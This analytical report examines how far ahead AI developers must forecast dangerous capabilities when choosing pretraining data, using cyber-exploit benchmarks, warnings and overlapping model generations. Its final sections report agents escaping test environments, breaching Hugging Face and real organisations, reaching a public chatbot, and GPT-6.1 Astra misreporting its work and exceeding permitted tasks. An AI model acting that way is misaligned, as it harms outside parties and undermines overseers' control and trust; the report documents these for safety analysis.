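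Extending these lines assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. The study mentions that growth in training computation may slow, which would bend the line downwards. The line could also bend upwards. Every model that raised the frontier on this scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type that uses the new reinforcement learning methods, and a line drawn before then would not have included them.

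Outside forecasters also have little data to fit. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) records 62 AI systems up to August 2026, of which only seven have both an estimate of training computation and a time horizon measured by METR. None of the closed models in the record released in 2026 has a computation estimate, and none of the 35 models with downloadable parameters has a METR time horizon. That leaves seven data points, all from closed models, for estimating how time horizons grow with computation. Developers are in a better position because they know how much computation their own models used.

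A trend describes the industry's best models, and a particular developer's next model may be well above or below it. The trend also doesn't account for what the developer knows about its own plans for data, size and post-training.

### Expert judgement

Somebody has to decide which of these sources to trust, so every forecast involves expert judgement. Experts can also take account of changes that haven't yet shown up in any data series. In its account of GPT-5, for example, Epoch AI considered cost estimates, pressure from competitors and the difficulty of testing new methods on large models, and concluded that OpenAI would probably use more computation for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI called this its best guess and listed reasons it might be wrong, such as a shortage of good training data.

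Expert judgements are hard to check. Developers now publish so little about training computation that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a judgement was right, and forecasters can't learn from errors they never see. Experts also read the same few published results, so agreement among ten of them may be much weaker evidence than ten independent estimates. Even a model's release date is difficult to guess. According to Epoch AI, many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, but OpenAI released it 21 months later.

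A developer's staff know far more about the coming model than outsiders do, but they aren't neutral. If they forecast that the model will be dangerous and the developer filters the data as a result, the developer may lose useful capabilities and perhaps sales. OpenAI's practice of registering a forecast in advance helps with both problems, because others can later compare the forecast with the result. In 2023 the company said it wanted to do this for various capabilities before training its large models, and hoped others would too.

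### How the error grows with the lag

The effect of the lag on a forecast is easiest to see with time horizons, since researchers have published several estimates of how fast they grow. If the time horizon doubles every D months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L ÷ D)

The slowest and fastest estimates used here both come from METR. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and at 89 days since 2024, both for tasks that models complete half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

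The table shows the growth for four lags. Two of them, 177 and 404 days, are the middle and high totals from the stage-length estimates.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days | Fastest ÷ slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 177 days | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| 404 days | 3.7 | 10.0 | 23.2 | 6.3 |

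Suppose the developer's last model had a time horizon of 10 hours. With a four-month lag, the three estimates put the next model's at 15, 20 or 26 hours, or about two to three working days. With a 10-month lag, they put it at 27, 57 or 107 hours, or about three to 13 working days. The developer could reasonably make the same data choice for all three four-month forecasts, but probably not for all three 10-month forecasts.

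The disagreement grows exponentially with the lag. The ratio between the fastest and slowest forecasts is

2^(L × (1/D₁ − 1/D₂))

where D₁ is the shorter doubling time and D₂ the longer one. With 89 days and seven months, this ratio doubles for about every five months of lag. Shortening the lag from 10 months to four therefore cuts the ratio from 4.0 to 1.7, even if nobody learns anything more about the true rate of progress. In practice the forecast may need to reach further than L. If the developer's latest measurement is already two months old at the corpus freeze, a 10-month lag requires a 12-month forecast.

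The three estimates cover different periods, so their spread is not a confidence interval, and the true rate could lie outside it. The 89-day figure is probably slightly too short, because METR reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that a correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The calculation also treats the last model's time horizon as exact, so any error in it carries over in full to the forecast.

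METR's time horizons are based on tasks, many of them in software, that test how well a model works alone, not how much it could help someone cause serious harm. A model could cross a biological threshold by answering questions that take an expert a few minutes, while one that can work alone for weeks could still know too little virology to be dangerous, especially if its developer had filtered its data. To use a forecast time horizon to decide what to do about virology papers, a developer would need evidence of how time horizons relate to biological risk, such as uplift trials on several earlier models with different time horizons.

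## How have capabilities turned out against what was expected when the data were chosen?

Checking such a forecast requires three dated facts about the same model: what the developer expected when it froze the corpus, what data it left out as a result, and what the finished model could do. No developer of a closed frontier model appears to have published all three. Companies publish test results, and sometimes a warning a few weeks or months earlier, but they rarely explain their pretraining data choices. The cases below are therefore only partial tests of the forecasts.

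### Claude Opus 5 and hacking

The best-documented case concerns cyberattack. According to the launch announcement of 24 July 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no forecast of the result, but presumably expected the model to be worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been.

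Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test uses about 830 entry points into 228 open-source programs. The model must find a flaw in a fully patched program without hints about where to look, and turn it into an attack. It earns 0.2 for causing a memory crash and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. Anthropic found that with safeguards off, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets, against 80% for Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted model. But Opus 5 earned the full score on only four targets, while Mythos 5 did so on 13.

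These counts are small. If the two models were equally good and the exploits were independent, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about one time in 20. Two other tests give stronger evidence of a gap. In Firefox 147, the model receives 50 kinds of crash from the browser's JavaScript engine and must build a working exploit from one of them. In ExploitBench, it receives 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine, together with the fixes, and can earn up to 16 points for each.

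| Model | OSS-Fuzz: some progress | OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | Firefox 147: full exploits | ExploitBench: average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0 | 1.2% | 3.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% | 5.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% | 10.14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% | 9.90 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 | 88.4% | 10.80 |

The rows for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview come from the Opus 4.8 system card, for which Anthropic ran ExploitBench three times per flaw instead of five. Small differences between those rows and the others therefore mean little.

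Opus 5 produced 31% as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59% as many on Firefox 147 and 75% as many on ExploitBench (99 against 132). The gap was widest when the model had to find the flaw itself and narrowest when the testers supplied it. "Far fewer exploits" fairly describes the OSS-Fuzz result but overstates the difference on ExploitBench.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found an even smaller gap when it tested early checkpoints on simulated networks. Opus 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts, comparable to both Mythos models. On a better-defended network that no model has fully beaten, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. UK AISI judged the three similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they had access.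 Its simulations had no human defenders, so they don't show how any of these models would do against a well-run company.

### What "training" means in Anthropic's statement

Anthropic writes in the system card's chapter on cyber capability that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but it does not make clear whether this includes the pretraining corpus. In the description of the training data, it lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, and mentions filtering by "deduplication and classification" without saying there what the classifiers removed. Anthropic used the same wording three weeks earlier in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, so it is probably standard text. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

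The word "tasks" suggests reinforcement learning, since pretraining consists mostly of documents. If so, Opus 5's pretraining data could still have included security manuals, descriptions of past attacks and large amounts of vulnerable code, and Anthropic could have decided to leave out the tasks months after fixing that data. It is therefore unclear whether the case tests the filtering of pretraining data.

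Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 isn't a clean test of withheld practice, because the models differ in other ways. Comparing models with similar policies is more informative. Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks for Opus 4.8 and did not optimise Sonnet 5 for cyber. In the same ExploitBench runs, Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits, Opus 4.8 produced two and Opus 5 produced 99. Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general capability, which is plausible because exploiting a program draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. If so, a developer can't keep a model weak at hacking just by giving it no practice.

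The jump would have been hard to forecast. On Firefox 147, the share of attempts that produced a full exploit rose from 1.2% for Opus 4.7 to 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Adding the same number of percentage points again would predict 16.4% for the next model. Multiplying the odds by the same factor again would predict about 43%, much closer to the actual 52.4%, but a forecaster could not have known which method to trust. If Anthropic froze the main corpus before May 2026, as the published dates suggest, it probably did not yet have the final Opus 4.8 results that both methods need. Anthropic built the Firefox test from crashes discovered by Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

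### The attempt to hold back Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that, while training Opus 4.7, it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them relative to its other skills. It did not say what methods it tried, at which stage of training, or whether it changed any pretraining data.

*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the system card for Opus 4.7 gives cyber scores close to those of Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, Opus 4.7 scored 73%, Opus 4.6 scored 74% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. Since Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, the flat cyber scores could mean that the effort to limit its cyber capabilities worked.

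The Firefox test gives a less favourable result. Opus 4.7 made at least partial progress in 45.2% of attempts according to thezvi's account, or 35.2% according to Anthropic's later card for Opus 4.8, where Anthropic does not explain the difference. Both figures are well above the 22.8% for Opus 4.6, so at least one cyber skill kept improving. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the effort achieved without a normally trained version of Opus 4.7 for comparison. The CyberGym score rose to 78.8% for Opus 4.8.

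After testing Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that the model's much lower cyber ability compared with Mythos Preview was in line with its expectations. This would have been much stronger evidence if Anthropic had registered the forecast before training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding score.

### Warnings issued when the model was nearly ready

Three other cases pair a public warning with a later determination.

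| Model | Hazard | Warning | Determination | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Biological and other weapons | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattack | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 |

Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against misuse and theft. Three months later, it activated them for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold for them, though it had not established this. The warning came after Opus 4's knowledge cutoff in January 2025 and shortly before its training data cutoff in March, so Anthropic might have had time to change the last additions to the data,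 but probably not the main corpus. It does not appear to have said that it changed either.

The expectation about Opus 4 was never clearly confirmed. Fourteen months later, Anthropic still wrote in the Opus 5 card that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes its comparable threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It has conservatively treated its models as having the ability.

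In June 2025, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected coming models to reach High, the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A month later it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had written as early as February 2025, in the system card for its deep research tool, that its models were on the cusp of being able to give such help. Even that was only 142 days before ChatGPT agent came out, less than the middle estimate of 177 days for L. The protections OpenAI described in June, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring its users, applied after pretraining.

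OpenAI said it had filtered some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It then fine-tuned the larger model for harmful uses, as an attacker might, and concluded that the model still did not reach its High capability threshold. OpenAI published no unfiltered version for comparison, so the filter may have contributed little to this result.

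On 7 August 2026, 99 days after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff of 30 April, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model would reach Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cyberattack. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It later shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

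No public statement appears to tie the Astra forecast to a choice of pretraining data either. If OpenAI's first alarming result came on 7 August and the lag was 177 days, the corpus freeze would have fallen around 11 February, six days after OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for cyber. Anyone choosing Astra's data then would have had to forecast that the first Critical model would follow the first High one within a single lag.

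All three warnings proved roughly right, but they are weak evidence of forecasting skill. The companies were close to release and probably already had partial results. A claim that one "cannot rule out" an ability is also hard to get wrong, because it is true whether or not the model turns out to have the ability.

### Forecasts from trends and panels

Trend forecasts are easier to check because researchers publish them with numbers and dates. UK AISI estimated in late 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling about every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and in May 2026 it reported that the newest models had exceeded that trend too.

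This revision would have mattered to a developer who used the first estimate to choose data. Over a lag of 177 days, the first estimate of doubling every eight months gives growth by a factor of 1.7, and the revised estimate of 4.7 months gives 2.4. Over the long lag of 404 days, the factors are 3.2 and 7.1. The first estimate would have been too low by a factor of about 1.4 over the shorter lag and more than two over the longer one, and by more for models that exceeded the new trend.

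Expert panels have also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records on questions that include the time horizon at an 80% success rate. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), FRI concluded that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, time horizon forecasts are becoming harder to score because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

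In an earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), FRI asked biosecurity experts when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median answer was 2030, but tests by SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. A developer that relied on the experts' forecast when choosing data in early 2025 would have regarded virology papers as a problem for a much later model. The test only measures answers to questions, though, so matching the virologists doesn't establish that a model could help someone make a weapon.

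Forecasts of general ability have done better. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was rising by about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best model in September 2026 would score about 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Opus 4.7 was also almost exactly on trend in Anthropic's own version of the index, according to thezvi, although Mythos Preview was above it. The exploit scores of Opus 5 show that a developer can forecast the average well and still be badly wrong about a particular hazard.

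### The costs of removing too little and too much

When a developer leaves too much in the pretraining data, it has to add safeguards later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for Mythos Preview and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later it released Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that blocks hacking and sensitive biology requests. The blocking continues and also affects customers with harmless purposes. For Opus 5, Anthropic allowed users to search source code for flaws and expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, which gives some idea of how broadly the earlier filters had blocked requests.

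The safeguards cut Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym from 78.8% to 1.0%. For Opus 5, one outside firm spent roughly 100 hours trying to get past the safeguards and completed a single task, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to carry over easily to other tasks. Two other testers completed none. These results apply only while Anthropic keeps the models on its own computers, since anyone with the parameters could run them without the safeguards.

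Dangerous abilities can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Safeguards against misuse by users would not have prevented these breaches, because Anthropic was running the models. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cyber evaluations.

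Some of the harm from removing too much security knowledge from the pretraining data would fall on defenders. Anthropic and roughly 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* (2026). A developer that had filtered out this knowledge would probably have lost much of this benefit. The number comes from Anthropic, though, and counts flaws found rather than flaws fixed.

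Ideally, a developer would weaken a model's ability to exploit flaws while keeping its ability to find them. Opus 5 came fairly close to this on OSS-Fuzz. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview made a big advance in exploitation, while its practical advance in finding flaws was unclear. The two skills can evidently develop at different speeds. But nobody has demonstrated a pretraining filter that separates them, and the available studies suggest that filtering works poorly on narrow topics.

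Filtering too little data is easier to detect than filtering too much. A test of the finished model can reveal an ability that the filtering failed to remove, but a developer can learn what excessive filtering removed only by training a second model on the unfiltered data. That is affordable for a small experiment but hardly for a frontier model. The lack of a famous case of excessive filtering is therefore poor evidence that developers have never filtered too much.

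### Are these cases a fair sample?

The best-known cases probably make forecasts look worse than they are, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to a model that exceeds a trend or reaches a new threshold than to one that performs as expected. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, neither of which came near Mythos 5 at hacking, belong in the sample as much as Opus 5 does, and so does OpenAI's accurate forecast for GPT-4.

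The determinations have the opposite bias. All three followed a public warning, so the sample contains no unfulfilled warnings and no dangerous abilities that took a developer completely by surprise. A company that privately expected a dangerous model, filtered its data and then found nothing alarming would have little reason to announce that.

Nearly all the cases also come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't publish the parameters of their strongest models and can rely on safeguards added later. Companies that do publish parameters have more reason to decide early and explain their choice, as Reflection AI did for Beam.

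Most of the measured surprises concern hacking, where filtering would have significant drawbacks and uncertain effects. Filtering experiments are most encouraging for biological weapons, but the two company determinations about those weapons were precautions, taken because nobody could rule out the danger. They don't establish whether the models were as dangerous as the companies feared, so they are not evidence of whether leaving the biology data in was a mistake.

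## How do overlapping model generations lengthen or shorten the lag?

The estimates so far follow one model from its corpus freeze to its first dangerous capability result. Large developers work on several models at once and often freeze the next corpus before they have tested the current model. A result can then come too late to change either corpus.

### Freezing a corpus before the last model has a result

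Suppose L is 10 months and a developer freezes a new corpus every four months. The table leaves out models from before corpus A.

| Corpus | Month of freeze | Month of first result | Newest result available at the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | None |
| B | 4 | 14 | None |
| C | 8 | 18 | None |
| D | 12 | 22 | A |
| E | 16 | 26 | B |

If the model trained on corpus A turns out to contain too much information about dangerous viruses, the developer will already have frozen corpora B and C. It can't change the data in response until corpus D, and it won't learn whether the change worked until month 22.

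With G months between freezes, the first corpus that can use the result freezes in month

G × (L ÷ G, rounded up)

Here that is 4 × 3 = 12 months. Two corpora freeze in the meantime, one fewer than the rounded figure of 3. With the middle estimate of L, 177 days (5.8 months), only one corpus would freeze before the result. With the high estimate of 404 days, three would.

Working on one model at a time would not bring the correction much sooner. A developer that waited for A's result would freeze its next corpus in month 10 and test the model in month 20, two months earlier than in the table. The overlap mainly adds models. By month 18, the developer also has the models trained on B and C, probably with the same excess of virology.

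Because of the rounding, a small cut in L may not let the developer use the result in an earlier corpus. If L falls from 10 months to nine, D is still the first corpus in which the developer can use the result. To use it in C, the developer has to cut L to eight months.

The forecast for D has to cover 12 months, because A's result is two months old at the freeze. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold over 12 months, compared with 5.7-fold over 10.

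The developer can still act on B and C. If each stage takes the same share of L as in the middle estimate, B has just finished pretraining in month 10, and C is about a quarter of the way through. Tightening the filter for the rest of C's run would have only part of the full effect. Restarting C would discard a little over a month of computation but, if nothing else slipped, would give a result in about month 19, three months before D. For B, the developer would have to rely on post-training and safeguards.

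OpenAI's published cutoffs suggest that a four-month gap between corpora is realistic. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have cutoffs of 31 August 2025, 1 December 2025 and 30 April 2026, which are three and five months apart. GPT-5.5's cutoff came ten days before GPT-5.2 was released and about two months before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack. Whoever chose GPT-5.5's pretraining data may have seen early results from GPT-5.2, but probably none from GPT-5.3-Codex. The cutoffs only roughly indicate when each corpus was frozen, so the real overlap may have been larger or smaller.

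### One base model, many releases

A developer can skip pretraining by continuing to train an existing base model. For every release built on that base, L starts at the same data freeze, so each release has a longer L than the one before. Reinforcement learning keeps adding capabilities to a model whose pretraining data the developer fixed long before.

Developers rarely say which releases share a base model. The table separates the dates that OpenAI and Google have published, as collected in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, from what outside observers infer.

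| Releases | Stated knowledge cutoff | What outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 (May 2024 to November 2025) | October 2023, June 2024, then September 2024 for the last two | One base model, to which OpenAI later added newer data |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 (December 2025 to March 2026) | 31 August 2025 for all three | A second base model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash (March 2025 to May 2026) | January 2025 throughout | A shared corpus, and perhaps shared base models |

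The evidence that GPT-4o through GPT-5.1 share a single base model comes largely from informal knowledge tests. Outsiders ask each model when particular people died and plot the share of correct answers by date of death. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 do badly on deaths in late 2023 but answer some questions about the first half of 2024 correctly. That pattern would fit a base model whose data end in October 2023, with newer text added in mid-training. Separately trained models would probably have different gaps in their knowledge, so a close match between whole curves is unlikely to be a coincidence.

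Refusals and the thinner coverage of recent events make these tests harder to interpret, as they do the one by Pęzik and colleagues. Pęzik and colleagues also found a break in the same month for nine developers, which suggests that models can show the same dip without having the same base model.

If the inference is right, OpenAI chose most of GPT-5.1's pretraining data around October 2023 and released the model 25 months later. The lag between fixing the data and measuring the model's capabilities would be somewhat shorter, since OpenAI presumably tested the model before release and may have frozen the corpus some weeks after the cutoff.

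Developers have practical reasons to keep an old base for so long. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model for GPT-5 because the alternatives were too slow. Reinforcement learning on a model the size of GPT-4.5 takes more time and computation per experiment, and a larger pretraining run would have delayed post-training by months. Competitors, especially Anthropic in coding, were putting pressure on OpenAI to release something sooner.

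Outsiders also use prices to guess whether GPT-5.2 had a new base. OpenAI charged 40% more per token for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, which suggests a larger model, and kept the price the same for GPT-5.3-Codex. It raised the price again for GPT-5.4, but that model can read over a million tokens at once instead of 400,000, which might account for the increase. GPT-5.4 does better than GPT-5.3 on knowledge tests about early 2025, so OpenAI may have repeated at least the mid-training. Some observers doubt that GPT-5.2 had a new base and think GPT-5.5 was the first model with one since GPT-4o. If they are right, OpenAI's choices for GPT-4o's corpus would still have affected a model it released in March 2026.

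The GPT-5.2 family also includes the clearest public example of a hazard that appeared after the first release. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 without treating it as High for cyberattack capability. Eight weeks later, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, which has the same cutoff, as High. If the two models share a base, post-training made the difference, and GPT-5.2's results were an underestimate of what a model with those pretraining data could do.

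Some outsiders suspect that OpenAI does this deliberately, giving the first release on a new base only enough reinforcement learning to beat the previous model and adding more in later releases. That would avoid sudden jumps in ability, but the first dangerous capability result on every new base would be low. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that training for later versions overlaps with the release of earlier ones. It describes holding back large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra". OpenAI restarted one large run on 28 August 2026, six days before it released GPT-6 Astra. Astra probably has a new base model. OpenAI described it as the product of "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it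 came from the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips.

Seven Gemini models from 2.5 Pro onwards, including 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash Lite, have a stated cutoff of January 2025. They can't all be one base model with different post-training, because Google sells Pro, Flash and Flash Lite as different sizes. Google may have trained several sizes on one corpus, or made the smaller models from the larger ones. It may also have added newer data without changing the date it advertises. If the corpus is the same, any hazardous biology text that Google left in it went into models released over a 14-month period.

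Reusing a base model or corpus helps a developer choose its next pretraining data. If a developer freezes a new corpus only every 12 months and the lag is 10 months, it always has the last model's results before the next freeze. It may also have results from several later releases on the same base, after more reinforcement learning, which are better evidence of what the data can lead to than the first release's results.

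### Earlier readings from related models

A developer may be able to learn about a model before it exists by testing a related one. The order of OpenAI's GPT-6 releases suited this. According to its release list, OpenAI released Astra, the largest, on 3 September, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. It had rated Astra Critical for cyberattack on 1 September, three weeks before it released the first smaller models. That gave it time to prepare safeguards, but OpenAI does not say that it used the result this way or that the models share a corpus.

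A larger model's result is an upper limit for the same developer's smaller models only for a while. Less than four weeks after Astra came out, OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. In November, Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reported that GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. A developer that assumes its small models will stay well below a tested large one could be wrong within weeks.

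Models with the same cutoff can also differ widely in dangerous abilities. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 both have a January 2026 cutoff, but in the Firefox test Opus 4.7 almost never built a full exploit and Mythos 5 usually did. The two differ in size, and part of the gap was deliberate because Anthropic had tried to limit Opus 4.7's hacking ability. Still, testing only Opus 4.7 would have revealed almost nothing about what Mythos 5 could do.

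More specialised sibling models can lengthen the lag. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to help build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI rated the model Critical, the same rating it had given Astra two months earlier. It is not public whether the two models share a base. If they do, OpenAI was still discovering that base's hacking capabilities six months after Astra's cutoff.

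Trial runs are another source of early readings. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this was to assess the model's behavior, check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. The company restarted the large run ten days later. The small runs informed a large one, but they tested whether the model would stay within its limits, and the base model already existed. No developer appears to have published a dangerous capability result from a trial run that it then used to choose a frontier model's pretraining data.

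Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), can shorten post-training because the student imitates the teacher's answers instead of discovering them through trial and error. A developer that has already tested the teacher also has a rough forecast of the student's capabilities.

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes a late-2024 claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but did not release it. Instead, SemiAnalysis claimed, Anthropic used the model to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score its answers. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion, a large unreleased model. The economic motive is plausible, since Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet.

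Understanding AI accepts that Anthropic trained the model but doubts that this was the whole reason for withholding it. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that the large training runs were disappointing. If the big model had been much better, Anthropic could have sold it at a high price, as OpenAI did with its strongest model, at $200 a month. Both explanations could be true. The claim is about improving a model, though, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic used results from Claude 3.5 Opus to anticipate dangerous capabilities in Sonnet.

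More recently, DeepSeek reportedly finished its V4 model by distilling several specialist versions into one. The specialists had gone through reinforcement learning, but the final model had not. It is unclear whether this saved time overall, because DeepSeek had to train the specialists first.

Even if post-training were much shorter, the result might not arrive in time to inform the next corpus. In the middle estimate, post-training takes 65 of the 177 days. If distillation halved that, L would fall to about 145 days, still longer than the four months (122 days) between freezes. The developer would have to cut post-training to ten days or less to get its result by the time the next corpus froze.

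Distillation can also undermine a data filter. A teacher trained on unfiltered text may write hazardous knowledge into the student's training data, so the developer has to filter the teacher's output too. Distillation also makes the student's lag ambiguous, because some of what the student learns originally comes from a corpus that the developer froze for an older model. Epoch AI similarly asks whether a small model's total training computation should include the computation for the larger model that wrote its data.

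### When training stops

In 2026 OpenAI interrupted its training several times after its agents got out of their test environments. In July, agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in September an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot.

| Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Case by case, under stricter controls |
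| Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Chatbot incident of 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 1 October |

The August holds mainly covered reinforcement learning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on products continued. The September hold was broader. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after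 security overhaul* (2026), so the hold lasted at most 11 days. It isn't clear whether the hold included any pretraining, in which a model normally uses no tools.

A hold on reinforcement learning adds its full length to L. A two-week hold in the middle of post-training would lengthen the middle estimate from 177 days to 191. The developer cannot use that time to improve the model's pretraining data, because the model has already trained on it. A developer that halts a pretraining run can change only the data that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI has not said that it changed any pretraining data during these holds.

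A hold can also affect later models. In the example with a freeze every four months, suppose the developer stops post-training and testing for three months from month 9 but continues to prepare data. A's result moves from month 10 to month 13, after the developer has frozen D. The first corpus that can use the result is then E, in month 16, so a three-month hold delays the correction by four months. A one-month hold would not delay the correction, because the result would still arrive before D froze. To keep a long hold from increasing the overlap, the developer would have to postpone the freeze of D as well.

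OpenAI reduced part of this problem by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. A developer that moves its dangerous capability evaluations first gets its next result sooner. But the new monitoring permanently takes up computation, and OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much as the running models it monitors. If post-training consisted entirely of running models and the company added no chips, 65 days would become 78. The real increase is probably smaller because the part of reinforcement learning that updates the model does not need this monitoring.

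OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests. This decision affected the release, not the data. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Mint adds that OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model more persistent on hard tasks and preventing unauthorised actions. Developers would normally try to correct such behaviour in post-training. The September incident involved a different model.

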